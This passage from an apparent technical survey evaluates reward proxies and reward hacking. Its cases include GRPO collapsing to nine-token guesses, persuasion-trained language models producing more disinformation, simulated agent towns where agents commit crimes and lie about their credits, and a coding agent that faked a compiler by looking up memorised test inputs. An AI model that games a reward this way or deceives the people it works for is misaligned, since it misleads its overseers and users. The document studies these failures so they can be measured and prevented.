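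Liu and colleagues also tried a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic. The designer can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy neglects. This version lost its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training. In their language-model test, an ensemble of reward models brought only a limited improvement over the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than their method.

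The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues trained at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. This doesn't require the true reward, but a higher r assumes a more favorable set of possible rewards, so worst cases at different values are hard to compare, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful. Their theory covers only a single policy, so it would apply to a joint policy under central training but not to agents that each learn from their own reward.

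### When combining proxies causes hacking

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adding together several proxies, none of them trustworthy alone, can lead to hacking even when each one measures something the designer wants. They define multi-reward hacking as the case in which every policy that maximizes the combined reward scores lower on the true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

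Li and colleagues' model has a primary reward, such as for a correct answer, and an auxiliary one, such as for a short answer, each worth 1 or 0. The first of two possible actions always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability η. The second earns both with probability η, and when it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. Suppose the combined reward treats the two alike, is higher for one success than for none, and never falls with an additional success. The first action then has the higher expected combined reward whenever η and ρ are below 1. GRPO is a common training method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, an idealised, noise-free version of GRPO converges to the first action from any starting point.

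With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the average of the two rewards as the training signal, the auxiliary action earns 0.55 and the other action earns 0.505. Training therefore picks an action that is correct 10% of the time over one that is correct 91% of the time. If the true reward depends only on correctness, this choice counts as hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the true reward gives correctness weight w and the auxiliary reward a smaller weight v, it counts as hacking when ρ × w is greater than v.

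Li and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training language models on mathematics. They added an auxiliary reward either for answers under 200 tokens or, as a deliberately flawed check, for negative final answers. The table gives the share of held-out problems that two sizes of the Qwen3 model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Short answers, 1.7B model | Short answers, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
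|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Under equal weights with the brevity reward, both models ended up giving nine-token guesses. A weight of 10% on the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so when every answer to a hard problem is wrong, a short one is reinforced just as strongly with a brevity weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1. The results were similar for programming, where the auxiliary reward was for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The smaller model solved none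 of the held-out problems under equal weights and 32.5% when rewarded for correctness alone.

The last row of the table is their remedy, which gives the auxiliary reward only for correct answers. With their settings, a correct answer scores 0.5, a correct answer that also meets the auxiliary target scores 1, and any other answer scores 0. To decide which reward should gate the other, they briefly trained the model on each one alone and chose the one that changed it least, on the theory that an exploitable reward leads the model into unusual behaviour. This method selected correctness every time. In the probes on the two Qwen models, the auxiliary reward changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did.

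These probes need some training, so they come later than a distance calculation. Li and colleagues caution that a reward that changes the model little may still be the wrong one, and their experiments used single models. A team that earns a reward for each approved step would easily meet the conditions of the theorem, because approval for a step is usually easier to get than success on the whole task.

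## Simulating the whole system and scoring it on the true objective

The distance between a proxy and G depends on the agents' joint behaviour, which is hard to predict before training when there are several agents. The designer can instead simulate the environment with every agent in it, train the agents on their proxies until their behaviour settles, and then score the outcome on a measure of G that was not used in training.

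The score has to be compared with a reference, such as the average G of the base policy or the G of the best arrangement. It also has to be measured after the agents finish learning, because G can rise early in training and fall later, as it does for the two rovers.

The measure of the true objective, G, has to stay out of training because anything that earns the agents a reward becomes another proxy. The measure can also become less reliable when designers use it to choose between proxies. If a designer simulates twenty proxies and keeps the one with the highest measured G, that score is likely to be too high, because the selection favors proxies whose scores were raised by chance. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it means the designer needs a fresh set of runs to score the chosen proxy.

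### Policies written by hand

The easiest version of the test to run involves no learning. The designer writes one policy that does the job properly and another that exploits the proxy, runs both, and compares their scores. Osei (2026) did this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* for a robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or put a rug over the dirt. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty. The true objective, G, is the number of loads that reach the bin.

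Over 20 random layouts, the exploiting policy, which covers any dirt it stands on, averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on G. The honest policy averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on G. A robot that did nothing would score 20 on the proxy, so both policies gained nearly all of the four points available above that baseline, and the sensor could not distinguish the two.

A test like this takes very little time and can show that a proxy fails to separate good behaviour from bad, but it doesn't show whether training would find the bad behaviour. In this case, training did find it. Osei trained an agent on the proxy for 500 episodes in one fixed layout, and its final policy covered two patches of dirt, delivered nothing, and scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on G. A second agent lost reward for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end, and also learned from demonstrations of the honest policy.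 It scored the same 23 on the proxy but 2 on G. The larger weakness of hand-written policies is that they cover only the exploits the designer has thought of.

With several agents, the designer writes joint policies, such as sending both rovers to A or sending one to each site. The designer should also check whether the good arrangement would last, by changing one agent's policy at a time and seeing whether that agent's proxy score rises. Sending one rover to each site fails this check, because the rover at B can raise its proxy score by moving to A.

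### Finding the equilibria by simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a systematic way to do this check. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on it. The analyst picks a few strategies for each agent, written by hand or learned, simulates combinations of them, called profiles, many times each, and records the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then uses the table to find equilibria, where no agent can gain by switching alone to another of the chosen strategies. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes the remaining step for a designer choosing rules or rewards, which is to compute the designer's own objective at the equilibrium.

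Wellman and his co-authors analyze an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder always offers the same percentage (30%, 50% or 70%) of what the next good would add to the value of its holdings. The table gives one bidder's average payoff over 10,000 simulations of each strategy profile.

| The other two bidders offer | Payoff from offering 30% | Payoff from offering 50% | Payoff from offering 70% |
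|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

In the only equilibrium where each bidder sticks to one strategy, all three offer 30% of a good's value. Suppose the designer works for the seller, so G is revenue. At this equilibrium the bidders keep 70% of the value of the goods they win, a total of 3 × 51.5 = 154.5, and the seller receives 154.5 × 30/70, or about 66. If all three offered 70%, the seller would receive 154. A trial with bidders who offered 70% would therefore have overstated revenue by more than a factor of two.

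The equilibrium is also specific to this auction. If five bidders all offer 30%, each earns 37.6, but one could earn 39.2 by switching to 50%.

The number of profiles grows quickly. If agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which cuts the auction from 27 profiles to 10. Thirty rovers with ten strategies would still have about 212 million. Checking a single candidate requires far fewer. If all thirty rovers use the same strategy, the analyst needs only nine more profiles, one for each strategy that a lone rover might switch to. Each profile takes many runs, however. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) used at least a million simulations per profile, and two million or more for most.

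Repeating the simulations matters because the payoffs are estimates. If every estimate is within some margin of the truth, the apparent gain from switching strategies is off by at most twice that margin. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into guarantees for a finite number of simulations. With high probability, every equilibrium of the simulated game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, and approximate equilibria of the estimated game are also approximate equilibria of the simulated one.

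These guarantees apply to the agents' payoffs but not to G. Suppose site B were worth 9.9 instead of 6. The rovers' split would then be almost an equilibrium, since the rover at B would gain only 0.1 by moving. If the payoff estimates were off by 0.05, a designer could not tell from them whether the rovers will split up, for a G of 19.9, or both go to A, for a G of 10. A careful designer would measure G at every profile that could be an equilibrium given the noise, and judge the proxy by the lowest value.

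A missing strategy can distort the analysis more than noise can. Suppose the rovers' menu contains only "always go to B" and "toss a coin". A rover that tosses a coin earns 8 on average and a rover at B earns 6, so at equilibrium both toss coins, and G averages 12. In real training, the rovers would learn the strategy the menu left out, and G would fall to 10. One remedy in Wellman and colleagues' survey is to search for a new strategy that does well against the current equilibrium, add it to the menu and repeat.

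This approach has been applied to the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in which research teams enter automated traders in a simulated market. In its supply-chain game, the organisers wanted to discourage agents from buying heavily at the start, and changed the rules several times without success. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical mechanism design*, estimated how the outcome depended on a key parameter of the rules. *Learning Bayesian Game Families* identifies this parameter as the cost of storage, tested at five levels. None of the five deterred early buying without sacrificing profitability, and Vorobeychik and colleagues concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to work. This result was more useful than a single failed test because it gave the organisers reason to stop adjusting the fee and change something else, and they could have had it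 before the tournament.

The method assumes that agents end up at an equilibrium, and language models may not. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in two standard games, one about sharing a network and the other, the Cournot game, about competing firms. The models tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, and their written reasoning was largely about fairness, though the results depended on the prompt and the model. Firms that cooperate in a Cournot game hold back output and raise prices, so if G is the welfare of buyers, an equilibrium analysis could be too optimistic about such agents. It is safer to simulate the models that will be deployed, with the prompts they will have.

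### Training language models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, carried out the full procedure with language models. The proxy was an audience's preference, and the withheld measure was how often the texts contained deceptive or harmful content. "Moloch's Bargain" is their name for trading alignment for competitive success.

The simulation has three markets. A model writes a sales pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post about a news article. The model is instructed to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini plays an audience of 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member comments on two competing texts about the same subject and picks one.

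El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the text that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Training used 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Evaluation used another 1,024, on which each trained model competed against the version from before this training. GPT-4o then checked every text for harm using five questions, called probes.

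In the table, a gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. The last three columns give the percentage of texts the probe flagged.

| Harm | Model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | Gain, text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
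| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
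| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where text feedback raised disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. El and Zou ran each probe three times, and the runs barely differed in this case. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its win rate, the proxy, rose. The two models' disinformation rates were far apart before training and close together after text feedback.

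The evidence on sales is much weaker. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. That 14.0% is the change from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches in 1,024. Untrained Llama's rate was 2.54% in two of the three probe runs, the same as in two of the three runs after text feedback. One low run before training accounts for most of the apparent rise. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more, to 1.43% under rejection fine-tuning, but its sales hardly changed, so its results show little sign of trading honesty for sales.

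The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different rows. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, but the 14.0% rise reported alongside it comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama with text feedback, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, both from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's own figures were 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The social-media figures (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement) do come from the same row. The mismatched pairs don't overturn the general pattern, but readers need the separate rows to see how much harm came with a given gain.

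The results also depend on what the probes count as harm. The disinformation probes check whether a text introduces numbers that are missing from the source. They catch a post that gives 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78, but they miss any false claim without a number. The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back", and it flagged about a quarter of the statements before any training. A designer might reasonably leave populism out of G. People checked 20 examples for each probe, and agreement was good for four of the five. The probe for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten cases that people labeled harmful.

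El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their design does not isolate its effect. In training, the two competing texts came from the same model, so no seller adapted to a rival that was also learning. A model trained to please an audience without any rival might have drifted in the same way. A stronger test would train both sellers over many rounds and compare them with a seller that trains alone. This would be affordable, since the whole study took about 75 GPU-hours plus calls to OpenAI's models.

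### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

El and Zou also checked their simulated audience against real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training with text feedback on the sales task and one written after. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made many of them and 19 people judged each pair, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

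This validates the gain on the proxy but doesn't test the harm rates. Nobody asked the participants whether the descriptions were accurate, and none of them bought a product and learned whether its description was true. El and Zou acknowledge that real users bring outside knowledge and may penalise invented claims, which could weaken the pressure towards deception. They also point out that if AI assistants come to do the shopping, the real customers will be models too, so a simulated customer will no longer be a stand-in for a person. That holds only to the extent that the assistants in use resemble GPT-4o mini.

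El and Zou repeated their experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home instead of by character sketches, and the results show how much can depend on a detail of the simulator. The gains on the proxy persisted and were mostly larger, but the harms were less stable. These are average relative changes over both models and both training methods.

| Harm | Audience of character sketches | Audience of demographic profiles |
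|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections: populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Social media: disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |

For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, disinformation on social media rose by 139% with the first audience and fell by 12% with the second. A designer using only the second simulator would have reported much less divergence, and the proxy scores would not have revealed the difference. When the people in a simulation are invented, it makes sense to invent them in several ways and check which findings persist. Here the rises in populism and misrepresentation were the most consistent, though the sales figures are small and noisy.

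A separate problem is that differences between runs are easy to misread, as a much larger simulation shows. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten language-model agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, limited resources, a constitution and a town hall where they could vote. Five such towns ran for 15 days under identical rules, and their outcomes differed enormously.

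| Models running the ten agents | Agents alive after 15 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes, no coordination |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Early crime that later levelled off |

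Each of the five towns used a different model for its agents, so the spread between towns is an effect of the model and doesn't measure chance variation. Akkil and his co-authors ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same. They publish one representative run for each configuration. Their report gives some reassurance that the large contrasts, such as ten survivors against none, are real, but without the spread between runs, nobody can tell which small differences are.

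The distinction affects one of the study's main conclusions, that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. The evidence for Grok is substantial. Criminal acts made up 4.6% of its agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The claim that Claude's agents behaved slightly worse in the mixed town rests on three crimes in 8,168 actions. Individual agents also varied a great deal. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town, while a third committed three.

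These agents had roles and rules but were not trained on a proxy, so the towns test assembled systems in general rather than any particular reward. The results still show how much the choice of measure matters. The Claude town had the fewest crimes of the five but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In nearly all of them, an agent claimed to have no credits left when the town's ledger showed that it did.

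Akkil and colleagues also used the ledger to check a language model's flags for deception. Of 44 flags in the mixed and Gemini towns, the records confirmed 17, contradicted or reclassified 10, and could not settle the other 17. Some of the false alarms were agents truthfully reporting a theft. El and Zou had no such records to check their probes against. A simulator can record exactly what happens inside it, so wherever G can be computed from its logs, that is a better measure than another model's opinion.

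### Testing the assembled system

Official guidance has begun to recommend this kind of test. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for Australia's government. The report advises organisations to "test the system, not its components". Agents that each pass their own evaluation can still fail together, and such failures often take several rounds of interaction to appear, so tests that use single questions and answers will generally miss them.

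*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results of component tests carry over to the whole system for ordinary machinery but not for agents. They carry over only if each part behaves in the system much as it did in testing and the engineer knows how the parts interact. An embedded agent breaks the first condition because its input is whatever another agent writes, which the tester never supplied. It breaks the second because the connections form only as the system runs. In the paper's example, a planning system has separate sub-agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each can produce a sound plan while assuming a different timetable, and the fault exists only once the plans are combined. The rovers are a simpler case, since each passes any test it takes alone.

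Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and a narrow range of actions, and adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. They also recommend deliberately causing faults, by removing a sub-agent, corrupting an intermediate result, delaying a reply or making two tools return contradictory results, to see whether the system contains them or amplifies them. Starting small is a sensible way to find bugs with little effort, but passing at that stage is weak evidence that the full system will pass. In Commons Harvest, four selfish agents managed the apple patches well, but five stripped them. The final test therefore has to use as many agents as the designer plans to release.

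Simulating the whole system takes many tests. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and Richard and colleagues note that the number of tests needed for coverage grows exponentially. Each test also needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks are simplified in response, which leaves a wide gap between what evaluators test and what happens after release.

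It is easy to underestimate how many runs a comparison between proxies needs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. Suppose two proxies lead to average values of G that differ by half the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, a designer needs about 63 runs with each proxy. Run one after another, these 126 simulations would take 21 hours for a team that finishes its task in ten minutes. For a town that runs for 15 days, they would take more than five years, unless the designer ran the towns in parallel. It is therefore best to start by repeating one configuration unchanged, because the designer can't estimate how many more runs a comparison will take without knowing how much G varies by chance.

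## Sensitivity analysis: finding the conditions at which a proxy fails

A simulation of the whole system tests a proxy under one set of conditions, some of which will change after release. Sensitivity analysis varies the conditions, in its simplest form one at a time, and measures how much and how suddenly the result changes. For a proxy, the result to track is G after training, or the regret.

Earlier examples suggest varying partners' behaviour, the number of agents and the reward weights. A rover's preference for A starts to lower G once its partner visits A more than 62.5% of the time. In Commons Harvest, four selfish agents kept the apple patches alive, but five stripped them. Both rovers on the site-value proxy switch to B when the bonus for visiting B exceeds 4. The designer can also vary the environment, such as the value of B, and the agents' capability, which includes model size,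 length of training and the precision of sensors and actions.

### A threshold in the two-site example

Under the split-value proxy, rovers at the same site share its value. When B is worth 6, this makes the rovers spread out. A rover whose partner is at A can share A and earn 5, or go to B and earn B's full value, so it goes to B if B is worth more than 5. If B is worth less than 5, A is the better choice wherever the partner is, and both rovers go there.

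| Value of B | Reward distance from G | Factoredness | Rover's gain from taking B over sharing A | G reached | Best possible G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 5.1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 4.9 | 0.35 | 1/2 | −0.1 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1/2 | −1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1/2 | −3 | 10 | 12 |

When B's value falls from 6 to 4, factoredness drops from 1 to 1/2 and the loss jumps from 0 to 4 out of 14. The reward distance rises only from 0.29 to 0.39, with no abrupt change at the threshold. As B's value falls further below the threshold, the distance keeps rising, but the loss shrinks because the site that the rovers neglect is worth less.

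Factoredness and the distance behave differently because factoredness depends on the order of a rover's two rewards, while the distance comes from a correlation over all four joint choices. A rover takes the larger reward, so its choice changes only when the order changes. Lowering B from 5.1 to 4.9 barely alters any of the rewards in the correlation, so the distance barely changes.

Factoredness detects the failure but gives no advance warning, since it stays at 1 as B's value falls from 8 to 5.1. The rover's gain from taking B shrinks over the same range, from 3 to 1 to 0.1, so it can serve as a warning. A designer who tested only B = 6 could see from the margin of 1 that a small fall in B's value would undo the good result. In a system too complex for such arithmetic, the designer can hold the other agents fixed in the desired arrangement, retrain one agent to do as well as it can for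 itself, and record how close it comes to gaining by a change. The smallest margin across all the agents shows how near the system is to the threshold.

How suddenly a proxy fails also depends on the agents. Under the split-value proxy, with B worth v (between 5 and 20), two copies of one policy that can't tell themselves apart each settle on visiting A with probability (20 − v)/(10 + v). This probability is 0.67 when v is 8, 0.875 when v is 6, and 1 when v is 5. Average G therefore declines smoothly to 10 as v falls to 5, and it is already low well before that threshold, at only 11.25 when v is 6.

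A designer who finds success at 6 and failure at 4 can locate the threshold by testing the midpoint and repeating. Five tests narrow it to an interval about 0.06 wide. Each test needs several training runs, particularly near the threshold, where the two choices yield almost the same reward and different runs may settle on different ones. The method assumes that the interval contains only one threshold.

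### Varying several conditions at once

Some failures occur only when two conditions change together. Suppose three rovers use the split-value proxy and B is worth 6. Two rovers share A, the third goes to B, and G is 16. If B's value falls to 4, the third rover stays there, because a third share of A is worth only 3.33. If B stays at 6 but one rover breaks down, the other two go to different sites. Neither change alone causes a loss, but if both happen, the two remaining rovers go to A and the loss is 4. In general, all the rovers go to A when B is worth less than 10 divided by the number of rovers.

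Global sensitivity analysis varies all the conditions together over their whole ranges. The most common version, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the result among the conditions. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains the first-order index of a condition as the share of the variance that one can expect to remove by fixing that condition. The total index also counts the condition's interactions with others. In words, the formula in *SSRCA* (2025), which applies it to agent-based models, is:

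total index of a condition = (variance of the result when only that condition varies, averaged over settings of the others) ÷ (total variance of the result)

Suppose there are two or three rovers and the value of B is 6 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. The loss is 4 in one combination and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 3. Fixing the value of B leaves an average variance of 2, which gives B's value a first-order index of 1/3. Its total index is 2/3, and the number of rovers has the same two indices. The gap of 1/3 between the indices comes from the interaction between the two conditions. A designer who started from three rovers and B = 6 and changed one condition at a time would have missed this interaction.

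Interactions between parameters can dominate in larger models. *NL4Py* (2018) applied the method to Wolf Sheep Predation, a standard predator-prey simulation, and found that interactions caused most of the uncertainty. The first-order indices became consistent only at sample sizes of 1,000 and 1,500. *How to restart?* (2020) used two sets of 77,000 runs to analyse a model of COVID-19 in public buildings. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes an analysis of another COVID-19 model that covered only two to four of its 14 parameters and still took more than 10,000 simulations. It adds that modellers often omit such analysis or do only part of it.

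Those analyses did not compare a proxy with a true objective. Such simulations are also quick to run because the agents follow set rules, but testing a proxy means training a whole team for every run. With a standard sampling scheme, five conditions and a base sample of 1,000 require 7,000 runs. At an hour each, run one after another, they would take over nine months.

Latin hypercube analysis is less demanding. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019) review it as one of three methods for agent-based models in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*. The designer divides each condition's range into equal bands and uses every band once, so 20 runs cover 20 values of every condition. The designer can also fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to a limited number of runs and analyse that instead. According to *Efficient computation of Sobol'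 indices for stochastic models* (2016), how well a surrogate's sensitivities reflect those of the original is largely an open question. A smooth surrogate would be a poor choice for the rovers because it would blur the jump at 5.

Sobol indices rank conditions but don't locate thresholds, and they depend on the ranges the designer chooses. If B varied only between 5.5 and 9, the loss would always be zero and the analysis would find nothing. The indices are best used to decide which conditions to sweep finely.

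When the agents are language models, prompt wording is another condition to vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends varying prompt wording, persona descriptions, starting conditions and model settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. It notes that researchers rarely do this. Wording has no natural range to sample from, and *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), which studied prompts in an epidemic simulation, acknowledges that no analysis can cover every possible change. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varies one selected component at a time. Small changes matter more in a group because one agent's altered output becomes a message or memory that other agents act on.

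### Nine proxies in four environments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) contains the classic sweeps of agents' capability. They trained agents on nine proxies in four environments, using neural networks whose sizes spanned two to four orders of magnitude, and measured the true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others substituted one consideration for another, such as speed for commute time, and one measured speed in only part of the road network.

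| Environment | Proxy | Did the true reward fall as models grew? | Was there a sudden transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
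| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward in larger models, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. In the best-known case, a trained policy controls cars that must merge from a ramp onto a highway. Smaller policies merge and slow the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies stop on the ramp, which raises the average speed of all the cars but lengthens the average commute because the passengers in the stopped cars are stuck.

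As a hypothetical example, suppose one merging car slows all 20 cars on a road from 30 to 27 metres per second. If that car stops instead, the other 19 continue at 30 and the average speed is 28.5. With ten cars, the average would be 27 in either case. Whether this proxy rewards stopping therefore depends on how many cars are on the road. A policy must also be capable enough to discover the strategy.

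In the pandemic environment, the agent sees test results each day and can raise, lower or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. Larger policy networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible infections may provoke unrest, and the proxy leaves out such political consequences. A health ministry might prefer the larger network's behavior, so whether it counts as a failure depends heavily on how much weight the true objective gives to politics.

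The glucose case also depends on whose objective counts. The summary of the nine proxies lists the objective as low health risk, but the experiment uses expected cost as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient who needs cheap treatment. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulator with the roles of cost and health reversed.

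Pan and colleagues also varied three forms of capability other than model size, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The proxy, which underweighted smooth movement, appears to be the same one that passed the model-size sweep, so a designer who varied only size would have approved it. In the traffic environment, rounding the car's acceleration to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic environment, more testing gave the agent better information, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the drop in true reward in these last two sweeps.

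Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from proxies that were unrelated to the true reward. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training and 30 runs of the policy with the highest proxy score. The correlations were lower after training but usually still strongly positive, even when reward hacking occurred. Only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation. The most highly correlated pairs did not show hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most, so correlation is informative, but a positive correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking.

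The evidence for sudden transitions has limited resolution. Pan and colleagues labelled 10 to 23 policies per proxy, leaving out ambiguous ones, for a later test of detectors that compare new policies with a trusted one. With so few policies, an apparent jump between neighbouring network sizes may be a steep but continuous change. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the trusted policy in the merging task had four hidden units.

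The study hardly tests mutual adaptation, which is a larger gap for a designer of multi-agent systems. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula that accelerates when the road is clear and brakes when the car ahead is close. In the bottleneck scenario, one to four trained cars drive among 10 to 20 of these. The fixed drivers react to a stopped car but never learn, and one policy controls all the trained cars. The other three environments each have a single learning agent. The sweeps therefore show that greater capability can make a proxy fail, but not how the threshold moves when all the agents become more capable together.

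### Whether the pattern holds for current models

Liu and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reuse several of these environments to test remedies rather than to repeat the sweeps. Studies of language models vary size and capability in other tasks, and their results conflict.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank as capability rose. This trend looks like the opposite of Pan's result, though the gap reflects lack of skill as well as reward hacking, since a weak model that tries honestly may still write code whose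 parts don't work together. *SpecBench* also tests finished models searching for solutions, without training them on the visible tests.

The 90th percentile of the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap on a particular project.

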